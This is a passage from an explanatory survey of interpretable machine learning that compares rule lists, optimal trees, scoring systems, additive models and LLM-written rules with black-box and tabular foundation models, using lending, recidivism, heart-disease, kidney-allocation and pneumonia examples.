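The CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%, with medium and high scores counted as "yes". Accuracy varied by about two points from one part of the test data to another, so the half-point difference between the models means little. Neither predicts well, since about 46% of the people faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

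The comparison also reduces the ten-level COMPAS score to a yes or no, which loses some information. But for a yes-or-no prediction, the more than 130 questions behind COMPAS gave no visible advantage over age, sex and criminal record. Even a two-rule list that left out sex was about as accurate.

Both models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. With COMPAS, outsiders can only guess at the reason. The rule list uses only age, sex and prior offences, so they can look for the reason there. Black defendants in the data were younger on average than white defendants and had longer records (4.4 crimes compared with 2.6). Whether a court should use criminal records in this way is a separate question, but people can debate it knowing how the model uses them.

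Rule lists become harder to read as they get longer, because each line applies only to people not covered by the earlier lines. Line 3 above mentions only having more than three prior offences, but it excludes the young men already covered by line 1. To know whom the last rule in a list of 20 applies to, a reader would have to remember the 19 before it.

### Optimal trees

A rule list is a tree in which one side of every question ends in a prediction. In a general tree, both sides can lead to further questions, which makes the search much larger. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees with four levels of questions and only 20 yes-or-no inputs.

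Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, developed an algorithm for this problem called GOSDT. It minimises the error plus λ times the number of leaves. After the first question, the best tree for the "yes" group does not depend on the tree for the "no" group, so the two can be solved separately. Different sequences of questions can also lead to the same group. Among the ten borrowers, asking about missed payments and then balances leaves borrowers 7 to 10, and so does asking in the opposite order. GOSDT finds the best tree for each group once and stores it for when the same group comes up again.

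It also calculates bounds for each group. Leaving a group unsplit adds the penalty for one leaf plus the group's mistakes to the objective, while splitting it adds the penalty for at least two leaves. If the group's mistakes make up less than a fraction λ of all the data, splitting it cannot improve the objective.

Numerical inputs are particularly difficult because every possible cut-off is a separate condition to consider. A risk estimate that takes 60 values in the data allows 59 cut-offs. Some earlier methods saved time by ignoring cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues show that this can exclude the best tree. In an example they constructed, it lowered the highest achievable accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

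In 2021, optimal methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Most of the later gains in speed came from giving up part of the search:

- **Guessing from another model.** *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a version of GOSDT that first trains a larger model and uses it to guess which parts of the search are worth doing. On the COMPAS and FICO data, it generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a competing optimal-tree product.
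- **Searching fully only near the top.** Babbar and colleagues noticed that good trees tend to make greedy choices near the leaves but not near the root. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore tries all combinations for the first few levels and assumes greedy choices below them. It can then improve the lower branches separately. On data about bicycle rentals it took about 10 seconds, while GOSDT took about 1,000. A simpler version took about one second.
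- **Estimating the cost of each question.** Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, uses a fast method to build a good tree below each possible question. If even that tree has too many errors and leaves, PRAXIS drops the question.

PRAXIS looks for the whole Rashomon set, which is all the trees that score nearly as well as the best one. On a version of the FICO data with 2,502 applicants and 65 yes-or-no inputs, it took 0.4 seconds, while an exact method took 52 seconds. On a larger data set about customers leaving a company, it took 35 seconds instead of 34 hours. In tests where Heile and colleagues could compute the full set, PRAXIS found at least 98% of it on average. A bank could search these trees for one that avoids inputs its applicants can easily manipulate.

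PRAXIS can also find a single best tree. On one data set of news articles it did so in under three minutes, while one exact method took more than 20 hours and GOSDT ran out of memory. But the faster methods do not normally prove that their tree is the best. Even on its strictest setting, PRAXIS matched the true optimum in 45 or more of 50 tests at each penalty level and came very close in the rest, so a bank using it loses little accuracy. However, the bank can no longer be certain that no better small tree exists, and that certainty was one reason to use an optimal method.

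Even a fairly large tree is easy to follow for a single applicant, because reaching a decision in a tree with five levels takes at most five questions. But that tree can have 32 leaves, and an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats all its applicants has to read every one. The penalty on leaves therefore matters more to the auditor than to the applicant.

### Scoring systems

Unlike a rule list, a scoring system adds up points, so several weak signs can amount to a strong one. An invented example for loan default might look like this:

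| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 3 |
| Balance above 60% of the credit limit | 2 |
| Fewer than 20 satisfactory accounts | 1 |
| External risk estimate of at least 75 | −2 |

A formula then turns the total into a probability of default:

| Total | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6% | 8% | 12% | 17% | 23% | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

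The formula for the chance of default is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(total − 5) ÷ 2.5)). An applicant with 18 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 74 and a balance at 40% of the limit gets one point, or a 17% chance of default. A missed payment would raise the total to four and the chance to 40%. The loan officer can use the table instead of a calculator.

The obvious way to make such a table is to fit a logistic regression, a standard model that gives each fact a weight, and round the weights. If the weights for the four facts are 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.8, rounding gives 1, 1, 0 and −1. A high balance then counts as much as a missed payment, and the number of accounts no longer counts.

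RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, avoids this by searching whole-number scores directly. It minimises the usual logistic regression error plus a penalty for each fact in the table. Like CORELS, it uses bounds to discard groups of scores, and it can prove that a score is optimal. The search can be slow when there are many possible facts.

FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues published in 2022, gives up that proof for speed. It works in three stages:

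1. It finds a logistic regression that uses only a few facts and has ordinary decimal weights.
2. It swaps facts in and out to collect other regressions that fit almost as well.
3. It multiplies the weights by various numbers before rounding them, and rounds in a way that keeps the added error small.

Multiplying the four weights above by 2.5 gives exactly 3, 2, 1 and −2, the points in the table. The formula divides by 2.5 to undo the multiplication. Because FasterRisk produces several tables of similar quality, loan officers can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

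Crude rounding can leave a scoring system with few useful thresholds. Angelino and colleagues examined a score that other researchers had made by reducing a model with 7,705 variables to three signs that a person stopped by New York police might have a weapon, worth 3, 1 and 1 points. With a threshold of one point, officers would search in more than 30% of the recorded stops, but with a threshold of two or more, they would find less than 25% of the weapons. Using CORELS rule lists of about the same size, they would find at least 40% of the weapons while searching in well under 25% of the stops.

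A reader can check whether each fact in a points table raises or lowers the score as it should, and whether the weights seem reasonable. However, a plain points table cannot express exceptions. If a high balance is a warning sign only for new customers, the table needs an extra row for "new customer with a high balance". A few such rows are manageable, but with many, the reader can no longer judge each row on its own.

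### Additive models

A points table treats balances of 61% and 99% of the credit limit as equal. An additive model replaces each row with a curve, so that the contribution of an input can change gradually. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, study a modern type called the explainable boosting machine. For a yes-or-no outcome, its formula is

log-odds = β₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

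The odds of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and the log-odds are their logarithm. β₀ is a starting value, each *fᵢ* is a curve for one input, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a surface for a pair of inputs that interact.

The algorithm learns the curves by cycling through the inputs. For each input, it fits a very small tree to the current errors using only that input, then adds a small fraction of the result to that input's curve. After many rounds, each curve is the sum of these small additions. The algorithm repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the curves, which makes them more stable. It then looks for pairs of inputs whose combined effect would improve the predictions.

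Suppose the curve for an applicant's balance is flat at −0.5 up to 30% of the credit limit, rises steadily to 0.8 at 80%, and stays flat after that. Compared with an applicant whose balance contributes zero, the predicted odds of default are about 40% lower for an applicant with a balance below 30% and roughly twice as high for one with a balance of 80% or more. Between 30% and 80%, the odds rise with the balance. If the curve suddenly dipped at 65%, the bank could check whether borrowers with balances near 65% really are safer or whether the data contain too few of them.

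Liyanage and Thayasivam compared models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000. The explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.928, against 0.927 for a leading black box. They used the machine's readable form to examine how it used sex, its fourth most important input. When they retrained it with a penalty for giving men and women different rates of positive predictions, sex fell to tenth place in importance and the AUC hardly changed.

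This does not show that the model had become fair. The number of people it predicted to be high earners fell only from 1,692 to 1,630 out of 8,141. Other inputs, such as occupation or family role, may now produce some of the effect that sex had on the predictions before. The curve for sex shows how much the model uses that input directly, but to find indirect effects a reader would have to study the other curves and how their inputs relate to sex in the data.

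Additive models are also the hardest of these forms to use without a computer. A model of the FICO data would need 23 curves, one for each input, and could include a surface for any of the 253 pairs of inputs. A person can inspect each curve on a screen but cannot add up a prediction by hand, and a surface is much harder to read than a curve.

### Rules that language models write

All of these methods need a table of inputs. A product review doesn't come with a column for "sounds exaggerated", so CORELS cannot use that as a condition. Language models can propose such conditions and judge whether they apply to a given text.

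Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, combine a language model with logistic regression:

1. The language model reads some labelled examples and proposes rules in plain language, such as "headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity".
2. It applies each rule to each training text and answers that the rule favours one outcome, favours the other or does not apply. The system drops rules that apply to less than 20% of the texts.
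3. A logistic regression gives each remaining rule a weight, which can be zero.
4. The language model sees the 20 texts with the largest errors and revises the rules or adds new ones. The system keeps at most ten rules and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

Yang and colleagues tested this on six yes-or-no tasks. They also gave the finished rules back to the language model and asked it to make the final decision, with and without the weights. The table shows accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model:

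| Task | Language model alone | Rules combined by regression | Rules given to language model | Rules and weights given to language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 53.9% | 70.9% | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| Signs of stress in posts | 64.7% | 82.3% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| More engaging headline | 61.2% | 67.0% | 66.9% | 65.2% |
| Highly cited papers | 62.5% | 64.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| AI-written text | 82.4% | 90.7% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
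| More retweeted post | 63.5% | 65.7% | 64.4% | 62.5% |

The regression did best on every task. Giving the language model, DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), the weights as well as the rules made it less accurate on five of the six tasks. On the citation task, its accuracy was only 57.3% even when it was also given the regression's predictions, which were right 64.6% of the time. Results for two other language models were less uniform, but the regression was still usually the best or close to it. Newer models may be better at combining evidence, but a regression does the same sum every time, and a reader can check it.

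In the headline model that Yang and colleagues print, the rule about surprise has a weight of 0.039, a rule about relatable situations has 0.005, and a rule about urgency has zero. Together, the first two rules can move the predicted probability by only about one percentage point in either direction. The model can pick the right side 67% of the time and still report a probability close to 50%, so that probability would be of very little help in deciding which predictions to check.

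RLIE is also less transparent than a rule list about loans. Anyone can check whether an applicant missed a payment, but RLIE relies on a language model to judge whether a headline is surprising. A reader can see how the judgments add up and can disagree with any of them, but nobody can follow how the model reached them.

Language models have done worse when they had to supply the numbers in rules. In *Large language models for generating rules, yay or nay?*, Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for rules to monitor COVID-19 patients, without giving them patient data. The language models wrote about three sets of rules, compared with the clinicians' 41, and many of their thresholds differed from the clinicians'.

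In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction* (September 2026), Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the training part of a set of 303 patient records and asked each, once, for a short list of rules. On 61 test patients, GPT-4o's rules were right 70.5% of the time and Claude's 80.3%, compared with 86.9% for an ordinary decision tree and 90.2% for a random forest. The difference between Claude's rules and the tree was four patients.

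The trained models and the language models' rules cannot have been tested on the same patients with the same labels, which is a more serious problem for the comparison than its small size. The reported figures imply that 29 of the 61 test patients counted as positive for the trained models, but 33 did for the rules.

Both lists predict "no disease" for patients with a large ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, unless an earlier rule applies. GPT-4o's list does the same for some patients who get chest pain when they exercise. Both findings are warning signs of heart disease. The most likely explanation is that the data coded disease as 0 and its absence as 1, the reverse of what the prompt said. The rules could then score well against the reversed labels, but a hospital that used them as printed would treat many sick patients as healthy. A cardiologist could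 spot this error by reading ten lines, but could not do the same with the random forest.

GPT-4o's list also has a smaller fault that readers can find without medical training. The first rule predicts disease if a patient meets three conditions, and the second predicts disease if the patient meets two of the same three, so deleting the first rule would not change any predictions. CORELS would never return such a list, because the useless rule would add to the penalty without correcting any mistakes. Alaswad and colleagues' prompt told the language models not to perform any statistical optimisation, so the study measures how well the models write rules without testing those rules. A language model that can run code could count each rule's errors on the training data, or pass its candidate conditions to CORELS.

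## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy

To see which kind of model predicts best, researchers train several kinds on the same data and compare their predictions on new cases. Even the best rule list of a given length may predict less accurately than another kind of model.

### Interpretable methods compared with each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests interpretable methods on 216 public tabular data sets. The task is to predict a number (regression) in 137 of them and a yes-or-no label (classification) in the other 79. The study uses nine methods for regression and seven for classification. Its total of sixteen counts four methods twice because they are in both groups.

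On regression tasks, explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a type of additive model, ranked first. They were followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), an additive model made of small neural networks, and a linear model with added squares and products of the inputs. Decision trees, plain linear models and nearest neighbours (which averages the outcomes of the most similar past cases) ranked last. The difference in scores between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, so a single formula can sometimes predict about as well as an EBM's set of curves.

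Classification produced no such ranking. EBMs had a small lead, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated to one another, did badly, but the other five methods had results too similar to rank. The main score was F1, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds. A score based on predicted probabilities did not make the ranking any clearer. The researchers also tried to use properties of the data, such as the number of cases and how far the two outcomes overlap, to predict which of two methods would score higher. This worked for most pairs of methods in regression but hardly ever in classification. A bank that wants a readable yes-or-no model therefore has to try several methods on its own data.

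The researchers also tested the methods on cases that differed from the training data. For regression, they left a quarter of the outcome range out of the training data and tested on that quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and the additive neural network still ranked highest, while decision trees fell in the ranking. A tree predicts averages of the outcomes it was trained on, so it cannot predict a value outside their range. For classification, they changed the share of "yes" cases by up to a factor of two, and the ranking remained as unclear as before.

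Sparse trees take longer to train, up to 100 times as long for GOSDT as for the greedy method. GOSDT's trees were much smaller, but their scores were slightly lower, which seems to conflict with the finding in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that optimal trees are more accurate. The choice of score may explain part of the conflict. GOSDT counts every error equally, so when "yes" cases are rare, it can make few errors overall and still miss many of those cases, which lowers its F1 score. No model had more than 300 seconds for its final training, so the extra time would matter little to a bank that retrains once a month.

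None of the sixteen methods is a black box, so the study cannot show how much accuracy a readable model gives up.

### Two comparisons with black boxes

Two studies from September 2026 do include black boxes, and they reach different conclusions. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that predicted who had ever had a heart attack from 442,067 people's answers to an American health survey. Of these people, 5.7% reported having had one. The models included logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees (many small trees added together, each correcting the errors of those before it) and two tabular foundation models (neural networks trained in advance on many other tables).

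Earlier studies of this survey had reported AUCs of about 0.89. Two of the 39 inputs were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, both of which may result from a heart attack. Researchers call this target leakage, where an input reveals the outcome because it comes after the outcome. The table shows the AUC of five of the models with and without those two inputs.

| Model | All 39 inputs | Without the two leaked inputs |
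|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the leaked inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the difference between the best and worst of the ten models afterwards. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. By that standard, the EBM was equivalent to every other model except TabPFN v2, which did slightly worse, probably because it worked from samples of 10,000 people instead of the whole training set. The EBM was also much faster. It made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

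Selbæk and Hammer, who mainly studied the quality of explanations, found a larger gap. Across eight yes-or-no data sets, the average AUC was 0.917 for black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. Replacing straight lines with curves closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from combinations of inputs, which this additive model could not represent. An EBM can include pairs of inputs and might have done better. However, 0.917 is the average of four types of black box, so picking the best one for each data set could have given a higher AUC.

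Differences in data probably explain much of the disagreement. Selbæk and Hammer chose datasets with many continuous measurements, such as the chemical properties of wines, and excluded those made up mostly of yes-or-no inputs. The health survey consists largely of yes-or-no questions and broad categories, so it has few curved relationships for a model to fit. Even logistic regression came within 0.0025 of the EBM on the survey, so a more complex model could add almost nothing.

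In Selbæk and Hammer's results, adding up the effects in the best post-hoc explanation of the black boxes gave predictions with an AUC of 0.895. The additive model fitted directly to the outcomes did at least as well. If a bank explains its black box with one curve per input, the loan officer learns no more about repayment from those curves than from an additive model. The black box still predicts better, but it does so by combining inputs in ways the officer never sees.

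### What a small AUC gap means in decisions

An AUC gap of 0.017 means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one person who repays, the weaker model ranks about 17 more incorrectly. Lenders make decisions about individuals, so the gap is more useful when expressed as a number of people.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues' figures allow this for a very small gap. They applied the models trained on the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey, with cut-offs chosen to find about 85% of heart attacks. For every 100,000 people in the 2023 survey, 5,440 had had a heart attack and 94,560 had not. The results would be:

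| | EBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.8395 | 0.8410 |
| People with a heart attack whom the model flags | 4,673 | 4,668 |
| People without one whom the model flags | 32,529 | 32,056 |

The EBM sends about 470 more people for an unnecessary check and finds five more cases, though those five could be due to rounding. Both models flag about seven people without a heart attack for every person with one. A clinic could avoid many more unnecessary checks by moving the cut-off than by changing the model.

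Interpreting the gap of 0.017 requires an assumption about how the scores are spread. If the scores of defaulters and of people who repay each follow a bell curve of the same width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(*d* ÷ √2). Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. An AUC of 0.917 corresponds to a *d* of 1.96, and 0.900 to 1.81.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants will default, and the bank sets its cut-off to catch 170 of them. The cut-off is then 1.04 standard deviations below the defaulters' average score. It is 0.92 standard deviations above the average for people who repay with the better model, and 0.78 above it with the weaker one. The better model therefore refuses 142 of the 800 people who would have repaid, and the weaker model refuses 175. A bank would have reason to ask what it gets in return for refusing 33 more good customers. These figures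 depend on the assumption that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, because two models with the same AUC can still differ at a particular cut-off.

### The newest tabular foundation models

The foundation models in the heart study date from 2025, and newer ones predict considerably better. These models learn from a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. A bank can give such a model the records of past applicants, their outcomes and a new applicant's details, and the model outputs a prediction without further training. The model is a large neural network, so it is a black box.

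Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) present the main public ranking of these models in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and gives a standard random forest 1,000 points. If one method is *g* points ahead of another, its expected chance of doing better on a data set is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*g* ÷ 400)), so a method with a 400-point lead should do better on about ten data sets out of eleven.

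*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the 99-entry ranking as it stood around the start of November 2026. The table below shows some of the ratings, and its last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each data set was, on average.

| Method | All data sets | Classification | Regression | Best method's error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4% |
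| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 | 3% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 21% |
| Random forest, standard settings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 34% |

By these ratings, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets, and Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98%. LightGBM, the EBM and the linear model were each rated as a blend of several tuned versions. A blend is harder to interpret than a single model, and a single tuned EBM scored 1,220. The ranking includes no rule lists, small trees or scoring systems, so it does not show how far behind they would be.

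The EBM does worst in regression, although it led the other interpretable methods in that task. LightGBM would beat it on 89% of regression data sets.

The leading models change quickly. Later in November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported 109 entries, with a newer version of LimiX-2 first and Kumo-Tabular 27 points behind. The two foundation models in the heart study score far lower. In classification, TabICL has 1,405 points and TabPFN v2 has 1,279, compared with 1,302 for the EBM. The EBM's good result in that study is therefore weak evidence about how it would compare with the models of late 2026.

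Elo ratings count wins, however narrow, so they exaggerate small but consistent differences. The last column of the table gives a better idea of how large the differences are. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on another foundation model, defines this measure as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, its error is 0.100, and an error 21% lower would mean an AUC of 0.921. By the calculation above, that is enough to matter to a bank. But going from 0.990 to 0.992 also cuts the error by about a fifth and changes very few decisions, and the average includes both kinds of case. The measure is also strict, since it compares each method with whichever of the 99 entries turned out best on that data set, which nobody can pick in advance.

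Rudin made her case for interpretable models before any of these systems existed. The ranking does not refute it for problems as noisy as lending or re-arrest, because it averages over many fields, and the heart study shows how little a black box can add in some of them. But nobody should assume the gap in accuracy is negligible without checking. The newer systems make checking easier because they need no tuning. A bank can run one on data from past applicants, measure how much less accurate its rule list or EBM is, and decide whether the difference justifies using a black box.

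*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of TabICL, a foundation model, with a weighted average of past outcomes to make the model itself more readable. For example, if three past loan applicants have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the new applicant's predicted chance of default is 70%. On 55 data sets, this version performed about as well as existing foundation models.

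A loan officer could look up the three applicants and judge whether they resemble the new one. But the weights depend on a similarity that the neural network calculates, and the officer cannot follow that calculation. The weights may also be spread over thousands of past cases, too many to look up. Miftachov and colleagues measure this spread and let the analyst concentrate the weights on fewer cases, which may reduce accuracy.

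### Images and text

Evidence on images and text is harder to compare, because the readable models for them usually contain a neural network. One common design, the concept bottleneck model, first scores an image for features with ordinary names, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can read the second step, but the score for wing colour may also carry information about the species that has nothing to do with wings. The model can then be accurate without using the named features as a reader would expect, so an accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether it is as readable as it looks. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines the sources of such models' accuracy on a standard collection of bird photographs.

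For text, Yang and colleagues' written rules did better than a language model alone, but the regression that combined the rules learned its weights from labelled examples. The comparison therefore does not show how the rules would perform against a black box trained on the same labels.

### Rules for clear cases, a black box for the rest

An organisation can use different models for different cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* tests one such combination on kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover never reach a patient, partly because they deteriorate while coordinators make offers. Coordinators can depart from the order when a kidney seems hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

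The models estimate the chance *p* that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order at 1, and the penalty for skipping the order unnecessarily at 0.5. The expected penalty is then 1 − *p* for keeping to the order and 0.5*p* for skipping it. These are equal when *p* is two thirds, so the coordinator should keep to the order when *p* is higher and skip it when *p* is lower.

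Two readable models make the estimate: a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule has a range that reflects the limited number of past kidneys it is based on. A model makes a recommendation only if the whole range lies on one side of two thirds. For kidneys with a very poor quality score and extensive scarring, the tree's range is 3% to 7%, so it recommends skipping the order. For one group with a good quality score but some scarring, the range is 49% to 71%, so the tree makes no recommendation. If neither model makes a recommendation, or their recommendations conflict, the kidney goes to XGBoost, a black box that stands in for a human reviewer in this study.

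On 21,574 test kidneys, the rules settled 93.5% of cases and XGBoost took the rest:

| How the case was settled | Kidneys | Accuracy of the combination | Accuracy of XGBoost on the same kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable models agree | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree decides | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest's rules decide | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| XGBoost decides | 1,393 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
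| All kidneys | 21,574 | 80.2% | 81.5% |

The combination makes about 290 more errors than XGBoost would alone. About 220 of these are among the 3,060 kidneys that only one readable model decided. If XGBoost decided those cases instead, the rules would still decide 79% of all kidneys, and overall accuracy would be about 81.2%, almost as high as with XGBoost alone. The study therefore uses the rules somewhat more than the evidence supports.

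The accuracy of 56.5% looks worse than it is because the models are designed to minimize cost, not the number of errors. If a kidney has a 60% chance of early acceptance, skipping the order is wrong six times in ten, but its expected cost is 0.30, compared with 0.40 for keeping to the order. On the cases the tree decides alone, its cost is still clearly higher than XGBoost's, at 0.287 per kidney against 0.224.

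The combination makes these errors, but it lets people check the reasoning behind most decisions in advance, because it relies on 113 rules that a committee of doctors could read. As a trial, the researchers had an AI agent compare the rules with 20 publications. The agent suggested keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and reversing eight. One of the eight skips the order for kidneys with a good quality score when a blood test points to severe recent injury. Coordinators have found such kidneys hard to place, but recent studies suggest that the injury alone does not necessarily make the transplant fail sooner. XGBoost learned from the same past decisions, but nobody could find such a rule by reading the model.

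### What the scores leave out

The kidney study measures accuracy against what hospitals did in the past, so a model scores well for predicting a refusal even if the refusal was a mistake. The researchers also excluded donors when coordinators had already placed the kidneys out of order. Those kidneys may include many of the hardest to place, which are the ones the system is meant for.

Benchmarks seldom test whether a model will work on a different population. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' models lost less than 0.002 of AUC on the following year's data, but those data came from the same survey in the same country. The first version of TabArena leaves out data in which conditions change over time. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a set of 142 data sets, some of which test models on later periods or on new groups of people. In classification, Kumo-Tabular's expected chance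 of beating LightGBM is about 82% on BeyondArena and 95% on TabArena. BeyondArena also has more very large tables, so changing conditions may not be the only reason for the smaller lead. It includes no EBM, so its results don't show whether such changes affect readable models more or less.

An average can also hide differences between groups. At a single cut-off, the EBM found 89% of the heart attacks among men and 75% of those among women, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The researchers nearly closed the EBM's gap by editing its curves. Using separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and can also be done with a black box.

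Bad inputs can affect accuracy more than the choice of model does. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification data sets, first clean and then altered in eight ways. On the clean data, TabPFN's average score was 0.854 and XGBoost's was 0.828. The most harmful alteration lowered these scores to 0.756 and 0.737, drops that were each more than three times the gap between the two models on clean data. The study did not include an interpretable model, so it cannot show whether one would have helped staff notice the bad inputs sooner.

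Finally, all these comparisons test a model working alone. With a weaker model, the lender loses 33 more good customers per 1,000 if loan officers follow it every time. Officers who can read the model might catch some of its mistakes and recover the difference, or they might overrule it when it is right and lose more. The kidney researchers leave for future work the question of how doctors and coordinators would interpret, trust or override the rules.

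## What deployed systems and legal duties show

Benchmarks test models on past cases, where nobody acts on the predictions. A few well-known examples from hospitals and prisons show what happens when people try to use the models, but writers often claim these examples prove more than they do.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a method that learns rules, and one rule it learned was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

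The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 20% of them would die with ordinary care but only 5% die with intensive care, compared with 11% of all pneumonia patients. A model trained only on which patients died will predict that patients with asthma have about half the average risk. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma will lose the intensive care that kept their risk low.

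Testing the model on more past patients would not reveal the problem. Those patients received the same treatment, so a model that rates asthma patients as low-risk would score better than a corrected one.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving out asthma as an input, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

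Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, so using a readable model did not reduce performance here. The model again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably because those patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The original researchers had not recognised these last two patterns, although some of their models were readable. Someone with medical knowledge still has to check each part of a model, which gets harder as models grow. A second additive model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only the largest terms for three patients.

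The researchers found the pattern in the readable models and inferred that the networks shared it. The inference is reasonable, but the story is often told as proof that a black box made a dangerous mistake. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the 2015 paper demonstrated such a mistake. The project never put the networks into use, so nobody knows how many patients they would have harmed or whether doctors would have overruled them.

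Whether the pattern is a mistake also depends on the model's purpose. The slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the uncorrected model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get, and asthma patients do fare better. A doctor deciding on treatment needs to know how they would fare without that care.

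### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

In July 2016, New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct", though he had not broken a prison rule in a decade. He had also trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had a job waiting for him. Police had arrested him 26 years earlier, when he was 16, for his part in an armed robbery in which a man died.

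*Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer Rodríguez wrote to for help, describes what he discovered. Question 19 on his form asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues", and the evaluator had ticked "yes". Rodríguez could see that this was wrong, but the company that sells COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he could not calculate whether the answer mattered. He compared his form with those of other prisoners. One prisoner's answer to question 19 had been changed from "yes" to "no", and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

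A prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, but the prison never produced a new score. In January 2017, Rodríguez went before the board again with the same high score, and this time the board released him.

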